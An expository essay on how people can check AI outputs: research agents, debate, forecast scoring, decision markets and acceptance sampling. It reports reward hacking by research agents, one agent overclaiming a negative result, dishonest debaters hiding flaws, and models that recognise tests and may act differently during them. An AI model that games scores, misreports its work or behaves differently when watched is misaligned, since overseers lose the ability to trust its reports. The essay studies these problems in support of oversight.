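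The reviewers' comments suggest why. In the first round, they often assumed that the proposed method would work and rarely considered details such as which existing methods to compare it with. In six projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the expensive human-rater studies that the AI had proposed. Excluding those projects did not change the conclusion.

All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the findings may not apply to other research. Testing them took around 4,400 hours of work, and reviewers still gave the final verdict, although they now had test results to look at.

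### AI researchers with and without a score

Two studies from 2026 gave research tasks to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did poorly in the study where experts judged their work and well in the one where they had a score to improve.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

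The agents began with hypotheses similar to the authors' own and did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running experiments that took hundreds of processor hours. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was poor judgment. The agent working on tables gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

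The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Their own review tool was right never to accept a draft, but a tool that rejected everything would have done equally well. Model-written reviews tend to focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, according to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

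Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures. Stronger models have come out since.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to retrain small language models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. Three to five public tests measured each kind. For each test, the agents received the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

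share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If retraining raised a model's score from 60% to 80%, the share was 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test fails to improve, so they could not succeed by improving only the easiest test. Each training attempt took about 30 minutes, and five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results.

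For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

The team also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

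A score makes it much easier to know when to stop. An agent with a bad method soon finds out, and a leaderboard shows which methods are worth developing. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or only because the experiment was too small. If someone had scored their detectors on a hidden collection of changed datasets, the tables agent might have done better. But the standards in the two studies also differed, because nobody asked experts whether the retraining methods would make a good paper.

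Using a score also transfers the research judgment to whoever designs it. Chen and colleagues had to decide which behaviours mattered and which tests measured them. The choice of tests mattered because improving the score on only one test did not carry over to others. Agents may also pursue the score at the expense of the goal. A monitor identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The team warns that its findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, or to dangerous behaviour that has no test yet.

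### Is judging easier than doing?

If judging research is easier than doing it, people could delegate research that they could not do themselves. Many tasks, such as factoring, are easier to check than to do. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike similarly argues that a person may struggle to find a bug in a large program but can confirm it fairly easily once an AI system has pointed it out.

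John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that judging work is not easier in general than producing it. His example is the halting problem: anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. His critics reply, much as Omohundro does, that a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop.

Wentworth answers that the producer may be looking for an output that only appears fine. His critics think that another AI system could then expose the flaw. That would often work, but it is easier to confirm a reported flaw than to establish that there are none. It is also not very reassuring that people have never seen a flaw too subtle to confirm, since they probably wouldn't have noticed one.

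These replies are less convincing for research judgments than for programs. A funder who sent back every proposal whose value wasn't obvious would probably reject some of the most original ones. An AI critic can point to the faulty line in a proof, but if it objects that a problem is unimportant, checking that objection requires another research judgment.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that some research is much harder to evaluate. He is optimistic about automating work that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and suggests using that automated work to help automate the rest safely. The hardest part is what he calls conceptual research, which he defines by how people can evaluate it rather than by the kind of thinking it requires. The retraining experiments support the first step of this plan, but they don't show that success there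 will help with conceptual research.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that the research will include tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, even if no AI system sabotages it. People and AI systems could then overlook the same errors and conclude that a dangerous system is safe. Adding reviewers can average out personal differences like those at NeurIPS, but not a mistake they all share.

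### Can debate help a weaker judge?

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to judge work they can't fully understand. Two AI systems argue opposite sides and keep narrowing their disagreement until a person can settle it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different. The judge only has to look up which version is installed, without reading the rest of the program. Training rewards whichever side wins, which should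 encourage both to make claims that hold up when checked this way.

Debate can fail when an argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it came up in experiments. Suppose a dishonest system gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The honest critic may know the conclusion is wrong but still has to choose a step to attack. If it chooses at random, it will pick a true step 99 times out of 100 and lose.

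Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by changing the critic's job. One system, the prover, still breaks the argument into steps, but the other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each step is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and claim it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. The prover can't identify the false step either, so it can't reliably find a wrong probability. But if the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be only about 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion.

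The same rule can also make a correct argument fail. If all 100 steps are true and essential, an estimator that gives each one a probability of 99% again reduces the conclusion to 37%, and the prover may be unable to show that the remaining doubt is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps have little effect on the probability of the conclusion. For example, an argument that a program works could rest on 100 tests, any 90 of which would be enough. Lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% would then make almost no difference.

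The method rejects any claim that has no stable argument, even a true one. An honest estimator can win on average against a false argument without doing much more computation than the prover. These guarantees assume that the prover can divide the problem into questions that people answer correctly, and that training leads both systems to play close to their best strategies. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong, so it had to be corrected.

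Experiments on simpler forms of debate have had encouraging but mixed results. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between language models raised human judges' accuracy on similar questions from 60% without help to 88%. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

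All these experiments used questions with known answers because the researchers needed to measure how often the judges were right. A debate about whether to study the soil bacterium might depend on whether farmers would pay for a 3% increase in yield, which someone could find out by asking them. It might instead depend on whether a modest, likely benefit is worth more than a small chance of understanding how soil bacteria work, and two judges who followed the debate perfectly could still disagree about that.

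## Can a forecast or strategic advice be trusted before the outcome is known?

A forecast can deserve some trust in advance if the forecaster has done well on similar questions, but a good track record doesn't certify any particular forecast. Suppose the AI system that predicted the price of the water utility's inhibitor has made 500 earlier forecasts about chemical prices, and four fifths of the events it called 80% likely happened. The utility then has good reason to take the system's next 80% forecast seriously, but can't tell whether the predicted event will happen. The record is weaker evidence if the earlier forecasts looked six months ahead and this one runs to the end of 2031.

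Good forecasters can also do badly on one subject. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics prize problems) by the end of the year. OpenAI released its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that September. A 5% event should happen one time in twenty, so this miss proves little by itself. But repeated misses in the same direction are a reason to trust these forecasters less on AI.

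### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports p, the expected score is:

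0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and is scored by squared error, where lower is better. Reporting 70% gives the best expected score, 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Such a rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their average score. If a contest rewards only first place, exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning even though it worsens their expected score.

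Telling two good forecasters apart takes many questions. Suppose their mean scores differ by 0.01, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of questions needed is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 780

Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* puts the number needed to distinguish forecasters reliably at around 100. Under the same assumptions, 100 would be enough only if the gap between forecasters were about 0.028 or more.

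The 780 questions also have to be independent. A hundred questions about oil prices in the same month may all depend on one war. If the questions take ten years to resolve, all 780 can be asked today, but the scores won't arrive until 2036, when the AI system that made the forecasts will probably be obsolete.

Single long-range forecasts are even less informative. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system gives a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. If the rate doesn't halve, that forecast will score 0.0049 and a forecast of 1% would score 0.0001, so the outcome will barely distinguish them.

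Researchers can use accuracy on short-range questions as a proxy for accuracy on long-range ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity. Some were experts in those risks and others were superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That is a small sample, and accuracy over three years may not carry over to fifty.

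### Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass?

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't require much knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. The other always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

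Always forecasting a 50% chance of rain fails if the weather changes. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of it by choosing forecasts partly at random. For example, if rain has been too frequent on days with a 40% forecast and too rare on days with a 50% forecast, the forecaster picks one of these two numbers at random for tomorrow. Rain would make the record at 40% worse and the record at 50% better, and a dry day would do the opposite. If the forecaster picks each number with the right probability, the expected changes nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

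An ignorant forecaster can pass a test that compares its forecast with a fixed benchmark. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose the benchmark treats ten days of weather as ten fair coin tosses, so each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster passes if it gives the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster can choose one sequence at random, declare it impossible and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. It will pass unless the chosen sequence occurs, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening.

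*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that if a test reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who doesn't know them can reliably pass it too. The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could pass the test by reporting it. A theorem about such games then implies that a single randomised strategy passes with high probability whatever nature does.

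Track records can still be useful. A user could require a mean Brier score below 0.2, which an ignorant forecaster can't guarantee. But this test would reject even a perfect expert on fair coin tosses, who would forecast 50% each time and score 0.25. Pomatto shows that a test can work if the tester rules out some possible patterns in advance, though not every such restriction is enough. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving hard computational problems.

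Comparing several forecasters also helps. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. In Foster and Hart's example, it rains every time one forecaster says 100% and the other says 50%, so the second forecaster fails the test. These tests can expose ignorance only if someone in the group is informed, so comparing ten AI forecasters that share the same mistaken view won't reveal the mistake.

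### How do AI forecasters compare with people in 2026?

The best AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as well as very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from sources such as economic databases. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would often show a gap that large by chance. The test did not detect a difference, but that does not establish that there is none.

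The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasting and so has a stake in the comparison, but the institute itself lists the age of the human data as a caveat and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

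It is also unclear how much the systems add to the information the benchmark gives them. On market questions, most entrants see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored a median of 51.5 out of 100 without the price, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have earned 70.9. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market more than the AI system, and a user whose question has no market can't count on similar accuracy.

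In spring 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared a team of the best AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, hiding the professionals' answers from the AI systems. Metaculus reported that the AI team scored −1.25 on a scale where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, in 2025, the AI team scored −20.03. This is rapid progress, but nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

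On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The Cup had hundreds of entrants, so first place probably required some luck as well as skill. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and its questions resolve within about four months, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts that run for years.

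The same report describes a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Profits from real bets are good evidence because nobody knew the answers beforehand. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and some of the people with the best returns will have been very lucky.

### Testing on events that have already happened

Developers who don't want to wait for the outcome often use backtesting, in which they give a model only information from before a past event and ask it to "forecast" that event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain how the answers can leak to the model in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

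The simplest leak is that the model's training data may describe the event. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore what it learned after the forecast date doesn't work, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something.

Search engines can also leak answers, even when the developer restricts them to older pages. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a search returned an article about the mechanics of the US Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, so its appearance in the results hinted at what was about to happen.

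The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a treaty will be signed by 2040. If the treaty were still unsigned, the question would be open and wouldn't be in the collection. A model that knows how the developer chose the questions can therefore answer yes without knowing anything about the treaty. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that would have resolved by now whatever the answer.

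Backtests can also be too small to support the claims people base on them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a model that seemed to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a mean Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. If the differences per question had a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, detecting a gap that small would take about 24,000 questions. The developers had also corrected the model's forecasts for overconfidence or underconfidence without doing the same for the crowd's. The result wasn't replicated on other questions.

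### What can anyone check before the outcome?

The simplest check that doesn't require knowing the outcome is logical consistency. If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Similarly, the price of the inhibitor can't stay below $7 until the end of 2031 without also staying below $7 until the end of 2029, so a forecaster who gives the longer period 60% and the shorter one 50% has made a mistake.

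A program can check thousands of related forecasts this way in seconds. Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. But consistent forecasts can all be much too low, for example if the forecaster wrongly expects a new factory to flood the market with cheap inhibitor.

Another method is reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to work carefully will usually do best by working out the answer carefully too. The method misses errors that both groups share. It also discourages people from using information that others don't have. If the other group will say 10%, a forecaster who has seen a confidential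 report that makes 40% more reasonable would get a worse score for reporting 40%.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that works without the outcome being known. Participants forecast one after another, seeing the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market may close at random. If the chance of closing is 5% each time, it collects 20 forecasts on average. Once closed, the market pays everyone except the last few participants according to how close they were to the final forecast. Later participants have seen more information, so the final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth if they use that information honestly.

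This design would miss an error in evidence that everyone relied on, such as a faulty price database. There is also little practical evidence that it works. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid participants according to the final prices, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the participants had expected payment based on the real results, so the market doesn't show how people behave when they know the outcome won't affect their pay.

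### Why is advice harder to score?

Advice is harder to score than a forecast because it compares options, and only one of them is taken. If the utility adopts the inhibitor and lead levels fall by a third, nobody can observe what would have happened with the old one. Lead might have fallen anyway because the utility replaced some pipes that year.

Conditional forecasts, such as "if the utility adopts the inhibitor, lead will exceed 10 micrograms per litre next year", can be scored if the utility does adopt it, but even accurate ones can mislead. If the utility is more likely to adopt the inhibitor when lead levels are already rising, a forecaster could correctly predict more lead with adoption than without it, even though the inhibitor reduces lead. Astral Codex Ten explains that prediction markets can't settle the causal question directly, because they can pay out only on events that people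 observe. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, but a utility can't rerun a year to test a different decision.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets as a way to get advice from many people. For each option, traders bet on how well it would work if the utility chose it. The utility chooses the option with the best price, pays out on that market and cancels the bets on the others.

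In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that traders can profit by misleading the person who decides. Suppose the market gives the new inhibitor a 70% chance of meeting the lead target and a higher dose of the old one 40%. A trader knows that the first figure is right but the second should be 65%. Traders earn the amount by which they improve the Brier score of the option the utility chooses. If this trader reports honestly, the utility chooses the new inhibitor, whose price needed no correction, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead raises the old inhibitor's figure to 71%, the utility chooses it. The trader's expected profit is then:

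(0.40 − 0.65)² − (0.71 − 0.65)² = 0.0589

The trader makes money, and the utility picks the worse option.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2011. The utility must give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the payments on the chosen option by that chance. For example, it could choose the leading option 98% of the time and the trailing option 2% of the time, and multiply payments on the trailing option by 50. The trader then earns the same on average for correcting an option's price whichever option leads, and so does best by reporting 65%.

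The remedy requires the utility to choose what it believes is the worse option 2% of the time. In this example, that lowers its chance of success only from 70% to 69.9%. But few governments would agree to a 2% chance of ignoring a flood warning, and traders may not believe that an organisation will keep such a promise. Payments can also be very large, because a trader who would normally risk $100 could owe $5,000 if the unlikely option is chosen.

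Even this scheme assumes that traders care only about their winnings. The inhibitor's supplier would earn about $261,000 a year if the utility adopted it, so losing $5,000 in the market to push up its price could be a good investment.

An organisation that faces the same decision many times can test advice more directly. A company that runs 200 similar water systems could follow the AI system's advice in 100 of them, chosen at random, and let its engineers decide in the rest. If lead levels fell further in the first group, the company would have good evidence that the advice helps on average in systems like these, though it would not know whether the advice was right for any particular town.

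## What do random spot checks guarantee?

A random spot check can put an upper limit on the share of bad items in a batch, but it can't show that any particular unchecked item is good. The guarantee comes from choosing the items at random, so the checker doesn't need to know how the producer works. This makes spot checks attractive for AI outputs that people can judge one at a time but that are too numerous for anyone to read them all.

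Suppose the water utility uses an AI system to answer 10,000 billing questions a month. If an employee needs five minutes to compare a reply with the customer's account, checking every reply would take more than 800 hours, while checking 50 would take about four.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws n items at random and accepts the whole batch if at most c of them are bad. With n = 50 and c = 1, a large batch in which a share p of the items is bad passes with probability:

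(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50·p·(1 − p)⁴⁹

The first term is the chance of finding no bad replies, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. If 1% of the replies are bad, the batch passes 91% of the time. The pass rate falls to 28% if 5% are bad and to 3% if 10% are bad.

The producer's risk is the chance that the inspector rejects a good batch, which is 9% here if the utility counts a batch with 1% bad replies as good. The consumer's risk is the chance that the inspector accepts a batch with the highest share of bad replies the buyer will tolerate. If that share is 5%, the consumer's risk is 28%, which most buyers would find too high.

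*A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) shows how to choose the sampling plan that requires the least work. In its example, a factory supplies batches of 1,000 pieces, usually with 1% defective, and the buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 5% defective. The resulting plan is to inspect 130 pieces, accept the batch if no more than three are defective, and otherwise inspect every piece.

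Allowing some defects in the sample can reduce the total amount of inspection. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares several plans for a stricter buyer and a better factory, all with the same 10% consumer's risk. A plan that allows no defects needs a sample of only 75 pieces, but it fails 29% of normal batches, so inspectors examine an average of 340 pieces per batch. A plan that allows two defects in a sample of 170 fails only 4% of normal batches, and inspectors examine an average of 205 pieces per batch.

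Most accepted batches can be bad even when the consumer's risk is low. If 5% of the replies in every batch from the utility are bad, the 50-reply plan still accepts 28% of the batches, all of which are bad batches. Dodge and Romig recognised in 1929 that a buyer would prefer a limit on the share of accepted batches that are bad, but that share depends on how often the producer sends bad batches.

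The utility gets a stronger guarantee if it checks and corrects every reply in a rejected batch before sending any. A batch with many errors usually fails and gets corrected, and a batch with few errors does little harm if it passes. Under the 50-reply plan, at most about 1.7% of the replies that customers receive will be bad on average, whatever the AI system produces. The worst case is a batch in which about 3% of the replies are bad. This assumes that the inspectors find every error and that the utility can hold the replies back until the checks are done.

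According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used sampling to test bullets during the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The international standard is now ISO 2859. Its first part, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), covers a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. Inspection becomes stricter when quality falls and lighter when it stays good, and inspectors can skip some batches from a producer with a good enough record.

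### The rule of three

A random sample with no bad items puts an upper bound on the error rate. If a share p of all items is bad, the probability that n random items are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean replies, the utility can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all replies are bad. If more than 1% were bad, a sample of 300 would be clean less than 5% of the time. A bound of 0.01% needs about 30,000 clean replies, as many as the system writes in three months.

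Finding a few errors weakens the bound. Reviewers of the AI system that compares NeurIPS papers with their code judged two of 120 findings (1.7%) incorrect. If the 120 were a random sample, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

The rule also assumes that inspectors notice every bad item. If they catch only 70%, a bad item has to be both drawn and noticed, so the bound after 300 apparently clean replies is 3/(0.7 × 300), or about 1.4%. The utility could estimate the catch rate by mixing 100 replies with known errors into the inspectors' work and counting how many they catch.

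That correction works if the inspectors miss errors at random, for example because they get tired, but it fails if they catch every wrong amount and never notice when a reply quotes last year's rules. Then even 30,000 apparently clean replies would give no upper bound on how many quote outdated rules. Planting known errors doesn't solve this, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

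### Why a sample misses rare disasters

Suppose a water utility's AI sends 10,000 replies in a month, and one of them tells a parent that contaminated water is safe for baby formula. A random sample of 300 replies has a 3% chance of including that one. For a 95% chance, the utility would have to check 9,500.

A sample is enough only if each error is tolerable on its own. A 1% bound allows up to 100 bad replies a month, which may be acceptable if each one only means that a customer has to make a phone call. Errors should also be reversible, because some bad replies will reach customers and the utility may discover a problem only in a later sample. Finally, errors should be spread across groups, because the average error rate can be low even when the rate in one group is high, as with the questions about rare diseases under conformal factuality.

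The same distinction applies to OpenAI's 722 mathematical preprints. If referees checked a random 60 of those without Lean proofs and found no mistakes, they could say that at most about 5% of that group were wrong. That would help a journalist judge the whole release, but a mathematician who wants to build on one theorem would still have to check it.

When failures must be extremely rare, confirming that they are can take impractically long testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one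 failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from a program one by one. They estimated that testers would have to remove about 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They do allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. This exception may not help with an AI system that answers questions. A developer can generate millions of answers overnight, but testers also have to decide whether each one is right. For prose, that takes either a person's time or a model judge, which makes mistakes of its own.

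### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Self-driving cars are a less extreme case. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, as Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They also found that estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for those cars.

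Ten years later, Waymo's robotaxis have almost reached the first figure, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was fatally hit by another vehicle, as Tucson.com's *Data* reports. The human figure also includes such deaths, whoever was to blame. Even if this was the only one, the fleet would now need about 435 million miles to meet the same standard. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

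We can still learn a lot about more common events from these miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that researchers funded by American car insurers studied 50 million of them and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less common. In Austin, though, the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than human drivers, according to Clubic. That may be chance or a local problem, and the overall average can't show which.

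Some safety researchers object that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so driving only has to add to the confidence those precautions justify. This is fair, but the contributor also accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove. If the earlier confidence rests on a simulation that leaves out icy roads, millions of miles on dry roads won't correct that omission.

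### Do AI outputs meet the assumptions?

A simple random sample of replies gives a valid bound on the average error rate even when errors cluster. That bound no longer holds if the replies are sampled in groups. Suppose the utility picks 30 conversations at random and checks ten replies in each. If the AI system misunderstands some customers from the start and then gets every reply to them wrong, the 300 replies contain only 30 independent observations. Finding no errors then bounds the error rate at about 10%, not the 1% that 300 independent replies would give.

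A random sample also provides little information about small groups of replies. If 500 of the month's replies concern lead in drinking water, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them. Even if all 15 are correct, the error rate for replies about lead could still be as high as 18%.

Stratified sampling helps detect errors concentrated in a small group of items, which a simple random sample can miss. It divides the items into groups and draws a random sample from each. A water utility that uses AI to answer customers could check 150 replies about lead and 150 about everything else. If all the sampled replies are correct, the utility can say with 95% confidence for each group that the error rate is below about 2%. To estimate the overall error rate, it weights each group's rate by the group's share of all replies. For example, if lead replies make up 5% of the total, and the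 samples show errors in 6% of lead replies and 1% of the others, the overall estimate is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.25%. The groups must be chosen beforehand, so the method can still miss errors concentrated in a group that nobody thought to separate, such as replies to customers who moved house in the middle of a billing period.

The way items are chosen for checking affects how widely the results apply. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to a chosen set of news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of all the answers and in 76% of those from Google's Gemini, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. Because the journalists chose the questions, 45% isn't the error rate for everything people ask. That same year, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health tested an AI adviser for clinicians in Nairobi.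 Doctors graded more than 5,000 randomly chosen patient visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors when clinicians had the adviser. This result applies to ordinary visits at those clinics, though it measures the care patients received and not the adviser's answers alone.

Inputs also change. If the utility introduces a new tariff on 1 July, a clean sample of June's replies is weak evidence about July's. The utility can avoid this problem by sampling July's replies before sending them, because the sample then comes from the batch being judged. But it can't do this for live chat, where customers read each reply immediately, so it has to assume that new questions will resemble earlier ones.

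A model update causes a similar problem. ISO requires inspectors to treat each production process separately, and a new version of a model is in effect a new process. If the developer updates the model every month, the utility can't combine three months of clean samples to reach 30,000 unless it has reason to think the versions make the same errors. ISO (2020) offers separate plans for isolated batches or batches from mixed sources. These plans don't rely on a producer's record and usually keep the consumer's risk below 10%.

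Software can behave differently during an inspection, which factory parts seldom do. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced their pollution only during them. Language models can often recognise tests too. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, but won't necessarily do so.

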